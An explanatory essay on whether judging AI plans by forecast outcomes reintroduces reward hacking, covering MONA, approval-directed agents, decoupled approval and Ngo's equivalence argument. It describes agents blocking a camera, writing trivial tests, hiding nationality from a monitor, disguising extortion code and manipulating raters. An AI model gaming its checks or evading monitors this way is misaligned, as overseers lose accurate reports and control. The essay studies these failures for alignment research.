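# Judging AI plans by predicting their outcomes: does outcome optimization return?

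## Judging a plan before it is carried out

Many AI systems now propose plans, such as a maintenance schedule for a railway, a trading strategy, or a change to a large piece of software. Such a system, called the planner, learns what to propose from the scores its proposals get. The evaluator, which assigns those scores, may be a person, a learned model, or a person using one. The overseer is the person or trusted system responsible for the scores, and either does the evaluating or delegates it.

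Under outcome grading, the evaluator waits until someone has carried out the plan and then scores the measured results, as a firm does when it pays its sales staff on commission. Under advance evaluation, the evaluator scores the plan before anyone acts on it, as a planning board does when it rules on a building from the drawings.

Outcome grading is appealing because results are what people want and the evaluator doesn't need to understand the plan. But the evaluator sees only a record of the outcome, such as a sensor reading, a sales figure, or a count of complaints. When the record is easier to change than the world, outcome grading rewards the planner for changing the record. Scoring plans in advance is meant to remove this incentive, since nobody can doctor a record that does not exist yet. Judging a complicated plan from its text is hard, however, so an evaluator might use an outcome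 predictor, a model that has learned to forecast what a plan will lead to. The dispute is over whether scoring in advance still removes the incentive when the score comes from that forecast.

### Reward, value and the critic

Much of the argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts that rule. A reward is the score the system receives after a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. If three steps bring rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and γ is 0.9, the return from the start is 0.81 × 10, or 8.1.

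A value function gives the return to expect from a given state if the system keeps following its policy. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the system starts in state s]

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Q-values therefore let us compare actions by all the reward expected to follow, not just the immediate reward.

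Nobody hands a system its values, so it has to estimate them. One standard method corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and η sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward and the estimate for s′. Repeating the update many times adjusts the estimates for earlier states to reflect rewards that come later. When a policy is trained alongside a learned estimate of this kind, the estimate is called a critic. Returns from single attempts vary a great deal, and Murphy explains that comparing each one with the critic's estimate as a baseline makes learning steadier.

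A critic is already a kind of forecaster, since it predicts reward, the number the environment returns. If that number comes from a faulty measurement, the critic learns to predict its errors too.

### How credit reaches a rigged result

Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour that the designer would not want. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is named after a training method that scores each step on its immediate reward plus the overseer's judgement of its future usefulness. It distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion because users rate agreement highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the strategy includes at least two steps that are all needed to earn the reward but are not enough on their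 own.

One of the paper's toy games shows how the multi-step kind arises. An agent on a grid can push two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera watching the hole ends the game when it sees a box fall in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the game continues and the agent can push both boxes in.

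The agent receives a reward of −0.01 for blocking the camera, but the move has a high Q-value because it lets the agent collect two points later instead of one. A method that strengthens actions with high Q-values will therefore strengthen this one, even though nobody wrote a reward for blocking cameras. A chess program learns to sacrifice a piece for a later advantage in the same way, and the calculation is the same in both cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning is good at finding preparatory steps that lead to later reward, and tampering with a measurement is one such step.

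### Supervising the process

Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, made a general argument against this sort of training in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). The essay places machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those optimised as a whole on their final results to those that break a task into steps people can understand and supervise directly. Its example of judging by process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

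Ought's case is partly about gaming. Designers cannot write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they train on proxies, and a proxy does not fully separate what looks good from what is good. More capable systems optimize the proxy harder. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution raises the score more easily than doing the work, a system will eventually cheat in that way. An evaluator that ignores outcomes does not reward such cheating.

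The rest of the case is about missing data. Results come quickly and cheaply when the task is to keep viewers watching a video or to persuade someone in a short conversation. They come slowly, or never, for the effects of a policy over thirty years. Training on outcomes will therefore make AI better at short-horizon tasks, whereas a process that people can check step by step might extend to long-horizon ones. Outcome predictors are most tempting where results are slow to arrive, but there nobody can soon find out that a forecast was wrong.

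Ought concedes that end-to-end optimisation can almost always do better on any one metric, and that it displaced more structured methods in computer vision and language processing. Ought hopes that a process-based system could defend itself by having one component reject changes that raise the score but make each part's role less clear. A reader replied beneath the essay that the people maintaining the system would face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome anyway, and would have little reason to install such a guard. This seems to be the weakest point in Ought's argument, but the objection is about whether people will keep supervising the process and doesn't challenge the claim that they would be safer if they did.

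The phrase "process supervision" can mislead because it now usually has a narrower technical meaning, referring to a process reward model, a learned model that scores the individual steps of a system's reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that these models learn from imperfect supervision, and that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. Scoring steps also does not by itself remove the dependence on outcomes. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a system maximising its total process reward will still choose the actions that are best for the final outcome, provided that no action that is worse for the outcome earns the highest cumulative process reward or ties for it. The paper treats a breach of this condition as a defect, which is correct when the outcome measure is sound. When a planner can rig the measure, however,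 step scores that meet the condition will also teach it to do so. Protection has to come from what the scores are based on, which dividing the task into steps does not determine.

### Planning as a service

Drexler (2019) reached a similar preference from engineering practice. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks, rather than a single agent pursuing goals in the world. Planning is one of these services, and his worked example is engineering design. A conversational layer turns a client's wishes into an informal concept, and another layer turns the concept into technical specifications. The core of the system then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against objectives and constraints, including constraints so ordinary that nobody states them. Designs that pass screening and compare well with alternatives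 may be deployed. The process still involves human judgement because finding out what people want is part of the design work.

All of this scoring happens before anyone builds anything. But the loop includes a simulator, and a simulator that is a learned model is effectively an outcome predictor. Experience with the finished products also informs later designs, so results still affect the system, though more slowly.

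Drexler also argues that an adviser's incentive to oversell a plan depends on what it optimises for. Let p be the probability that a client adopts the plan and v the value of the result if the client does, and suppose that rejecting the plan yields nothing. An adviser that optimises for results in the world maximises p × v, and it can raise p by exaggerating benefits and hiding risks. An adviser that optimises for results on condition that the client adopts the plan maximises v alone, so it has no incentive to oversell. This does not make v the right quantity to maximise, and Drexler acknowledges that avoiding options that meet an objective perversely depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

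He also distinguishes models that predict events from models that predict whether people would approve of an event if it happened. An approval model will miss consequences that nobody foresaw, but it can still flag a plan whose intended consequences people would reject.

Ought and Drexler give forecasts different roles. Ought's essay describes three versions of a business adviser. The outcome-based version learns from business returns. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them thoroughly. An intermediate version uses predicted long-term metrics, but only to choose among actions that already look about equally good to the supervisor. Ought therefore treats the use of forecasts as a partial return to outcomes and allows them as a tie-breaker, whereas they are central to Drexler's design loop.

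### A city and its road injuries

Suppose a city wants fewer recorded road injuries, and its planner has proposed three plans. Plan A rebuilds the most dangerous junctions. Plan B changes the rule for which injuries officials must report. Plan C is a safety campaign that would do little, though its paperwork closely resembles that of past successes. The city also has an outcome predictor that correctly forecasts the number of recorded injuries per year under A and B but is badly wrong about C.

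| Plan | True cut | Recorded cut | Flawed predictor's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rebuild junctions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B: change the reporting rule | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| C: resemble past successes | 5 | 5 | 60 |

Suppose first that the city grades outcomes. It tries each plan in a different district and checks the register a year later. B gets the best result, 45, and the planner learns that proposals about reporting rules do well. This can happen even if everyone acted honestly, because the register measures reports, which B changed.

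If the city scores the plans in advance with an accurate forecast of the register, it gets the same figures a year sooner (20, 45 and 5), and B scores highest again. Drexler's conditional rule does not help, because B's recorded cut if the city adopts it is still 45. An approval model might help, because people tend to object when told that a city lowered its injury count by counting fewer injuries.

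The flawed predictor scores plan C highest, at 60. The city spends a year carrying it out, and the actual result is 5. Outcome grading would have revealed C's poor result at the end of that year, so advance scoring does worse on this plan than the method it replaces. The planner learns to make proposals look like past successes.

An overseer who must see why a plan works before approving it chooses A, because rebuilt junctions slow turning traffic and separate cars from people on foot. The overseer can see just as clearly how B works, and rejects it for that reason. The overseer rejects C too, because its only support is a resemblance. If the city followed Ought's middle version, it would use a forecast only to break ties among plans that passed this inspection, and only A would pass.

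The overseer's success depends on seeing all of plan B in one proposal. In January, the planner could instead propose only moving the injury register from the hospitals to the roads department, an administrative change that does not affect the count. In June, it could propose that the department adopt its own narrower definition of an injury, which the department had no power to apply while the hospitals kept the register. Neither step alone reduces the number of recorded injuries, but together they reduce it by 45. Splitting the plan this way turns single-step reward hacking into multi-step reward hacking, and an overseer who reads only the January proposal has much less information to judge it by.

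A real city would probably train its outcome predictor on years of its own injury records. The predictor would score a plan before anyone acted on it, as the overseer does, but its score would be an injury figure, as the register's is. Which of these evaluators does it resemble more?

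## The view that forecast-based approval removes the incentive to rig results

One answer is that the predictor resembles the overseer, because its score is final before anyone acts. Changes to the injury register in June cannot alter a score that the planner received in January, so if training uses only that score, the planner has no reason to prepare in January for a rigged count in June. On this view, it makes no difference whether the score came from a person's careful judgment or from a model trained to forecast. MONA is the most developed version of the idea, though its designers accept only some kinds of forecast. The idea's roots go back about ten years before MONA.

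### Approving actions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay, which also appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, starts from the worry that if machines that pursue goals are as clever as people, their goals may shape the future as much as ours do. Christiano instead proposes an agent that always takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Such an agent still has to make predictions, but it predicts the overseer's opinion of an action.

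Christiano expected these agents to keep most of the benefits of goal-directed ones while being easier to define and more robust to mistakes. An overseer who grades outcomes directly must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which is much harder than rating the next action. He thought such an overseer was probably overkill for the agents people would be building.

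But a rating must reach the agent through some channel, such as a database or a person at a keyboard, and the action under review may interfere with that channel. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar, Krakovna and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the agent take one action and ask for a rating of another, which it samples separately.

Asking the overseer to rate a separately sampled action, instead of the one the agent is taking, can remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose that tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives during that step, and that the agent currently tampers one time in five. If the agent always asks about the action it is taking, only tampering gets the extra 10. If it asks about a separately sampled action, the extra 10 arrives one time in five whichever action it asks about, so every action's average rating rises by 2. The order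 of the actions stays the same, and the extra rating doesn't lead training to favour tampering. This fails if the interference depends on the question, for instance if the agent can persuade its overseer that tampering in particular is a good idea.

Uesato and colleagues compared their agents with others that also learned from approval one step at a time but always asked about their current action. The comparison matters because a short horizon alone might have prevented tampering. Approval in these experiments came from another agent's Q-network rather than from people, and that agent's behavior served as the ideal for the rest. Because a Q-network is a learned estimate of future reward, approval was already a forecast. In real tasks where nobody can write the reward as a program, people would give the approval instead.

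### MONA's objective

MONA keeps the approval and the short horizon but drops the separate question. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained system can come to take account of the future. In foresight through optimisation, the training algorithm carries later rewards back to earlier steps, which is how the camera-blocking move came to look good. In foresight through reward, whoever sets the reward thinks ahead and gives more to steps that seem useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) gets most of its power from foresight through optimisation. MONA removes that entirely and relies on foresight through reward.

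The objectives are short enough to compare directly. In state s, with s′ as the next state, ordinary RL favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

where v(s′) is the value of the next state. Myopic optimisation drops the second term:

r(s, a)

MONA puts a different term in its place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward for what the step achieved, which is often zero partway through a task. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Both v and rᴬ concern the future, but v depends on the rewards the planner actually receives, however it obtains them. Farquhar and colleagues require that rᴬ not depend on any direct observation of the action's results.

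Within that limit, they allow approval to come from a hand-written rule, a model of human preferences, or a language model's assessment. It could also come from a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen, or from thousands of hours of research into likely consequences. They consider some of these sources safer than others, and rank them by how closely the approval follows the outcome.

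The case for MONA depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can judge a single action more easily than a long sequence, because a single action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. The second is that a hack confined to one step usually does less harm, because designers can choose steps small enough to have limited effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Better oversight widens that area, whereas MONA removes the reward for using strategies outside it, so the overseer does not have to recognise a bad strategy to avoid teaching it.

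Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns money by operating a computer. Suppose it stumbles on extorting people by email, and a basic scanner of outgoing code catches it. If the developers keep training it against the scanner with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to disguise the code, because disguised code brings in money later. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for the infections it cannot kill. Under MONA, the disguising step gets no extra reward, because even an overseer who has never thought of the trick will see no reason to rate it above an ordinary step.

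### What the theorem covers

The formal version of the argument uses a causal influence diagram. Its nodes stand for the agent's decision, the states of the world and the quantities that training maximises, called utility nodes. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a node if it could do better by controlling that node directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved that this incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the node, to a utility node.

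In ordinary RL every reward up to the end of the task is a utility node. An action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ in which its step receives a score, that state affects the next one, and so on:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Every state and reward from step i onwards lies on a chain like this, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, training for aᵢ maximises only the instantaneous reward and the approval for step i. Chains run from the action through sᵢ to those two scores. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from them back to either score. A MONA agent therefore has a control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards (Theorem 3.1).

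In the road-injury example, ordinary RL would credit the January transfer of the register with the 45 that arrives after June. MONA would credit it with the overseer's approval in January, which would be low if the overseer saw no point in moving a register.

The agent still has an incentive to control the current approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. If an outcome predictor replaces the rater, the agent gains by finding proposals that the predictor overrates, such as plan C with its borrowed paperwork. Single-step hacks also remain possible, since a planner that can put all of plan B into one proposal still gains if the evaluator favors a lower count without checking how it was achieved.

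The theorem also concerns incentives rather than behaviour. A step that happens to prepare a later hack might earn high approval for unrelated reasons, and a model might have goals from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that shorter horizons exclude a given class of hacks. They argue that a planner is unlikely to find a long and convincing hack by accident. This seems right for elaborate hacks, but less so for something as simple as moving a register.

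The diagram also cannot settle whether judging plans by forecast instead of by observation protects anyone. It has no arrow from later states to the approval, and a forecast adds none because it is made before those states occur. But a good forecast can match those states as closely as an observation would.

### Three experiments

The team tested MONA on two language-model tasks and one toy game. In each, ordinary RL and MONA received the same feedback on every step. They differed only in whether training carried rewards from the end of the task back to the beginning. The language-model tasks had no separate approval signal, and the score for the first step served as the approval.

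In the test-driven development task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but it is not instructed to consider how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

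The rating for test quality counts a tenth as much as the score for the code, so an agent trained with ordinary RL could lose the whole rating and still earn more reward if its pass rate rose by more than ten percentage points. It didn't even have to lose the rating, since a trivial test can be valid and correct.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test supplied a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later, its code always returned a constant. Over ten random seeds, ordinary RL produced high scores on the agent's own tests but poor scores on the team's held-out tests, where MONA did much better despite scoring lower on its own tests.

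Easy tests would have satisfied the stated criteria just as well as good ones, so it is not obvious why MONA's agent wrote good tests. The podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, about this in June 2025. Lindner answered that the model has no initial tendency to write trivial tests, and that the rating model probably favours thorough tests even though its instructions mention only correctness. He thinks human raters would have roughly the same preference. This is a reasonable defence, but the team never tried a rater that scored correctness alone. MONA only removes the incentive to write easy tests, so the incentive to write good ones has to come from something else.

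The model also sometimes used a single-step hack on this task, writing code with a special case for each test input. The length penalty limited this.

In the loan task, the model reads a synthetic application for $5,000 and writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. To give the model an incentive to use nationality, the team labelled each application by whether income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then assigned nationality to match the final label every time. Cash flow therefore matches the label only 70% of the time. A decision that matches the label earns 1 and any other earns −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor, which is another copy of the model, penalises any summary that mentions or hints at nationality.

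Over five seeds, agents trained with ordinary RL scored above that ceiling, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The team then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that their decisions depended on nationality. They had learned to encode it in the summary in a form that the monitor missed. The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect them.

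The monitor contributed little to these results. In one experiment the team reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so that training rewarded mentions of nationality. The results barely changed, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this limited what it tried. The monitor's score was the approval in this task, so the experiment is good evidence that cutting the link to later rewards works, but it shows little about how good the approval has to be.

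The team also checked whether the hack spanned two steps by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen model and comparing that model's decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the agent gained little from making the decision itself, so it was mostly exploiting the way the model already read summaries. Later, it developed a scheme that relied on its own second step.

The Camera Dropbox game tests longer sequences, with a 4 × 4 grid and up to 50 steps. Here the team did construct a separate approval. They computed the best policy for the reward they intended, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, and used that policy's value function as the approval. This approver was the most favourable kind of forecaster, because it estimated what a planner that never cheats would go on to earn.

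With that approval, the fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents that optimised over longer horizons did. The team repeated the comparison using a neural network and PPO, a standard RL algorithm, with ten trials of each method. Ordinary PPO settled on blocking the camera, while MONA settled on pushing a single box into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed this difference using the public release.

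MONA might have succeeded only because its agents never tried blocking the camera. To rule this out, the team started MONA from a policy that always blocked it, and training removed the behaviour. When the team set approval to zero, agents avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval did, but they had to optimise over a longer horizon to solve the task. In this game, then, the short horizon prevents hacking, and agents need approval to solve the task within it.

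The 2026 extension comes closer to testing a learned forecast. One of its approval methods replaces the perfect approver with a classifier that learns to predict outcomes. In a pilot with learned approval, hacking did not return, but the agents were under-optimised and did not learn the task well. This is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe, because agents that can barely push one box into a hole have had little chance to learn the cheat that uses two boxes.

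### The designers' advice

Despite these results, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems. They wrote that today's risks are limited, that MONA almost by definition earns less measured reward, and that developers should improve their monitoring first. They expect the trade-off to change once people can no longer reliably detect or correct reward hacking. It might change sooner where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. In the comments on the team's blog post, a co-author added that little serious reward hacking was happening at the time and that the core team had moved on to other work.

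By June 2025 Lindner was somewhat more optimistic about trying MONA, though this was not really a reversal of the earlier advice. He told Filan that it might plausibly improve performance in the near term. He added that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is almost MONA already, because it typically optimises one response at a time. He suggested judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. He conceded that the team had not produced the realistic demonstration it wanted, but thought that newer models would make one much easier.

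### Whether small errors in approval are safer

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, also argues that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe worth pursuing, whereas small errors in approval probably won't. A machine that earns points for collecting berries has a reason to acquire power and resources, because these help it collect more berries. Approval gives it no such reason unless the overseer endorses the power-seeking, and a person who saw a machine trying to take over the world to collect berries would object. Shah also cites a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles because circling scored points, and argues that nobody watching would have approved of this.

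Whether he is right depends on what "small" means. Suppose a task has T steps and no single reward is wrong by more than ε. The total for any course of action is then wrong by at most εT, so the course with the highest measured total falls short of the best by at most 2εT. Now suppose each approval is within ε of the step's true long-term value. Each choice then loses at most 2ε, and T choices lose at most 2εT. The bound is the same, so approval has no advantage here. It may even do worse, since a long-term value is usually harder to estimate than a single reward.

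Shah's argument works much better for errors that are large but rare. The injury register is accurate except when the roads department can redefine an injury, and then it is wrong by 45. Ordinary RL rewards every step that leads to that situation. If the overseer approves each step separately, a mistake in June affects only the June step, so the planner has no reason to move the register in January.

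Suppose a rigged result needs ten steps and the overseer wrongly approves each one with probability 1 in 10. If the mistakes are independent, all ten steps pass once in ten billion times. People have recurring blind spots, so the real figure would be far higher. But if a single outcome predictor scores all ten steps, one error about where they lead makes the approvals go wrong together, and the chance is closer to 1 in 10. The small-errors argument therefore supports an overseer who judges each step on its merits much more than a predictor that applies the same forecast to every step.

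Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training and a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, has raised a related objection. In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, sees that it will sell well, and approves the paragraph without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Approval based on this imagined result rewards the start of a long manipulation.

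Lindner accepts that a scheming policy could score best under MONA, but he doubts that training would find one, because training moves by small steps from an ordinary starting point and preparations for a hack tend to look odd to people even when they can't say why. More broadly, Ngo doubts that anyone can train a highly capable planner without predicting results and rating them. Shah replies that people often judge actions without first working out the consequences, and that an overseer with its own AI assistance can be more capable than the planner. Their disagreement is largely about how overseers would arrive at their approvals in practice.

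In conversation, Filan and Lindner worked out more exactly when approval fails. An overseer who does not foresee the high score gives the preparations no credit, and one who foresees it and understands how the planner will get it disapproves. Approval can fail when the overseer foresees the score but cannot see that the route to it is bad. Lindner thinks people are rarely in this position, but he agreed that a prediction market could be. A model that outputs only the expected number of recorded injuries is in this position whenever it accurately forecasts a rigged count.

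## The view that an accurate forecast of outcomes is outcome grading by another route

Lindner expected such cases to be rare, but Richard Ngo had argued in 2020 that they would be normal for any planner good enough to be worth training. In his view, if an evaluator scores each step as the planner takes it, the score has to reflect where the step leads, or the planner will never learn to do anything difficult over a long period. Once the scores accurately reflect where steps lead, they teach the planner the same choices that outcome grading would, even though they are given before the outcomes occur.

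Myopic training amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so the score for a step has to account for consequences many steps away. Ngo reasons that seeing the next state adds little to such a score. He therefore writes the score as M(s, a), which depends only on the state and the action, and calls M the approval function. A person's rating, an outcome predictor's forecast, and a measure of how closely the planner copied an expert all fit this definition.

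### From total reward to approval and back

The derivation starts from the optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), which is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. If a leads to state s′, then

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. (If chance plays a part, the last term is an average over the states that might follow.) A planner that always takes the action with the highest Q* earns as much total reward as any planner can.

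Suppose an evaluator knows Q* and gives it as the approval, so that M(s, a) = Q*(s, a). Under myopic training, the planner learns to take the action with the highest M in each state. That action also has the highest Q*, so the planner learns the best policy for total reward, even though training never carried reward back from a later step to an earlier one.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the same result in MONA's terms, as Theorem C.3. MONA's approval covers only the future, so they set

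rᴬ(s, a) = E[v*(s′)]

where v* is the value function of an optimal policy. Adding the instantaneous reward gives rᴵ + rᴬ = Q*, and the rest follows as before. They present the theorem as an "existence proof" that MONA can find the best policy for any task if the approval is good enough, which is reassuring about performance. But "best" refers to the reward that the task pays out. If rigging the measurement pays most, a MONA planner with ideal approval and perfect training will rig it.

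The derivation also runs in the other direction. Take any approval function M at all, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Moving the last term to the other side gives M = R + γ max M, which is the equation for Q* with M in place of Q*. If approvals are bounded and γ is below 1, only one function satisfies that equation, so M is the optimal Q-value for the reward R. The same holds with γ = 1 in a task with a fixed number of steps, if approval after the last step counts as 0.

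Adding up R over a whole task shows why this works. Write V(s) for the highest approval available in state s, and dₜ for the amount by which the planner's choice at step t fell short of it. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … = V(s₀) − (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

V(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so the planner cannot change it, and no shortfall can be negative. The planner therefore earns the most total reward by taking the most approved action every time, which is what myopic training on M teaches. Ngo concludes that every myopic training setup has a long-horizon equivalent, but notes that the equivalent reward can be hard to calculate when there are too many actions to check.

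### The link to reward shaping

This cancellation has a well-known relative in reinforcement learning. Designers often speed up learning by adding hints to the reward, such as points for moving towards a goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Careless hints change what the agent should do. If it gains points for approaching the goal and loses none for retreating, it can go back and forth for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this type to the form of the hints and gave a safe form. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each move

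F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent leaves a promising state, it loses the extra reward it gained on entering, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

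Ngo's reward R fits this pattern. Suppose training scores each action by its shortfall, M(s, a) − V(s). A planner maximizing this score will take the most approved action whether it looks one step ahead or a hundred. R is the same score plus a shaping term with −V as its potential, so it has the same best policy.

Suppose the potential is a perfect forecast, v*(s), the most total reward that can be earned from state s. The shaped reward then equals Q*(s, a) − v*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A planner that looks only one step ahead then chooses as well as one that considers the whole task, so shortening its horizon no longer protects anyone.

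A wrong forecast has a more lasting effect in myopic training than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving potential-based hints makes the same updates as one that receives no hints but starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values. So in ordinary reinforcement learning, a forecast added as a hint works like a first guess, which real rewards later correct. Myopic training has no later rewards to correct it. With an accurate forecast, the planner learns what outcome grading would have taught it, but with a wrong one, such as the forecast for plan C, the safety campaign, it keeps learning the same mistake.

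### Thorough tests and easy tests

A two-step example with invented numbers shows the equivalence. As in MONA's test-writing task, a planner writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Thorough tests and easy tests are equally correct, so both score 1 at the first step. The planner's best code passes thorough tests at a rate of 0.6 and easy tests at a rate of 0.95. Later rewards are not discounted. The table gives the score for the first step under four kinds of evaluator.

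| What the evaluator scores | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness plus an accurate forecast of the pass rate | 1.6 | 1.95 |
| Correctness plus a forecast that misses the trick | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Correctness plus an opinion of how useful the tests are | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The accurate forecast scores easy tests 0.35 higher, which is the difference between the two pass rates. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the first step with the same values, 1.6 and 1.95. Here the evaluator assigns them before the planner writes any code, and the planner still learns to write easy tests because the evaluator has already predicted the reward they will bring.

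The bottom row shows the converse. The overseer thinks thorough tests are more useful and so adds 0.5 for them and 0.1 for easy ones. Ngo's formula turns the resulting approvals into rewards by subtracting the best score available at the next step, which gives 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 for thorough tests and 1.1 − 0.95 = 0.15 for easy ones. Adding back the later pass rates gives totals of 1.5 and 1.1, so an ordinary long-horizon learner that received these rewards would also write thorough tests.

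But nobody would have thought to write that reward without first seeing the overseer's approvals. It gives 0.15 for easy tests instead of 1 because it deducts the later gain in advance, and a designer needs the approvals to calculate that deduction. The converse is therefore a much weaker objection to approval than the first half of the derivation. Another participant in the discussion of Ngo's argument pointed out that a program that scores every action at random also has an equivalent reward, and nobody would infer that a planner trained on random scores will seek power. To learn whether an approval function is dangerous, we have to look at how the evaluator computes it.

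Shah made a practical version of the point, arguing that an overseer who approves individual steps has already worked out which ones deserve credit. Converting the approvals into a long-horizon reward discards that work and makes the planner redo it.

### What the equivalence leaves open

Theorem C.3 requires the value function of an optimal policy, which no overseer has for a hard task. Farquhar and colleagues also consider an expert who is competent but not optimal. The approval is then E[v(s′)], where v is the value function of the expert's own policy, and the planner chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Theorem C.4 states that the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert's from every state. They describe this as one step of improvement on the expert, whereas imitating the expert gives none.

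The injury register example shows the effect of one step. Suppose that in January the planner can either rebuild junctions, for a recorded cut of 20, or move the register. Moving it produces no recorded cut until the roads department narrows its definition in June, and then produces a cut of 45. An honest official would never narrow the definition, so the official's value function assigns 0 to a moved register, and approval based on that function favours rebuilding by 20 to 0. An optimal value function assigns 45 to the moved register and so favours moving it.

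The official's approval therefore stops the planner from setting up the trick, but not from completing it. If somebody else has already moved the register, the planner will narrow the definition in June because doing so earns it 45. This is the planner's one step of improvement on the official, because the theorem defines improvement by measured reward.

The protection also lasts only while the forecasts come from the official. Suppose the city replaces the official's value function with the newly trained planner's, and that planner does narrow the definition in June. A moved register is now worth 45, so the next round of training favours moving it in January. Each further round extends the effect one step earlier. Reinforcement learning textbooks call this procedure policy iteration, and it ends at the optimal policy.

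An evaluator also cannot reward a trick that it does not foresee. In the third row of the table, the evaluator expects honest code after either set of tests, so easy tests gain no advantage. Grading by forecast is fully equivalent to grading by outcome only when the forecast includes how the planner will use the opening it has created, and many overseers will know less about that than the planner does.

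Ngo notes that the equivalence assumes the planner cannot influence the training setup. If the planner can overwrite its feedback at certain moments, ordinary reinforcement learning will steer it towards those moments. A myopic planner may learn to overwrite its feedback when it can, but it has no systematic reason to seek the opportunity. Ngo grants this advantage but thinks it unimportant, because breaking into training code is too hard for a planner to do by accident, and one that did it on purpose would already have the wrong goals. This argument is weaker for planners built from language models, which know a good deal about software before their training on rewards begins. His stronger reply is that influencing a human rater is also tampering, and a planner could easily do that by accident.

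Finally, the equivalence applies to the best possible policies, which training may never reach. For this reason, Lindner doubted that a planner would learn a long hack, even where it would score best.

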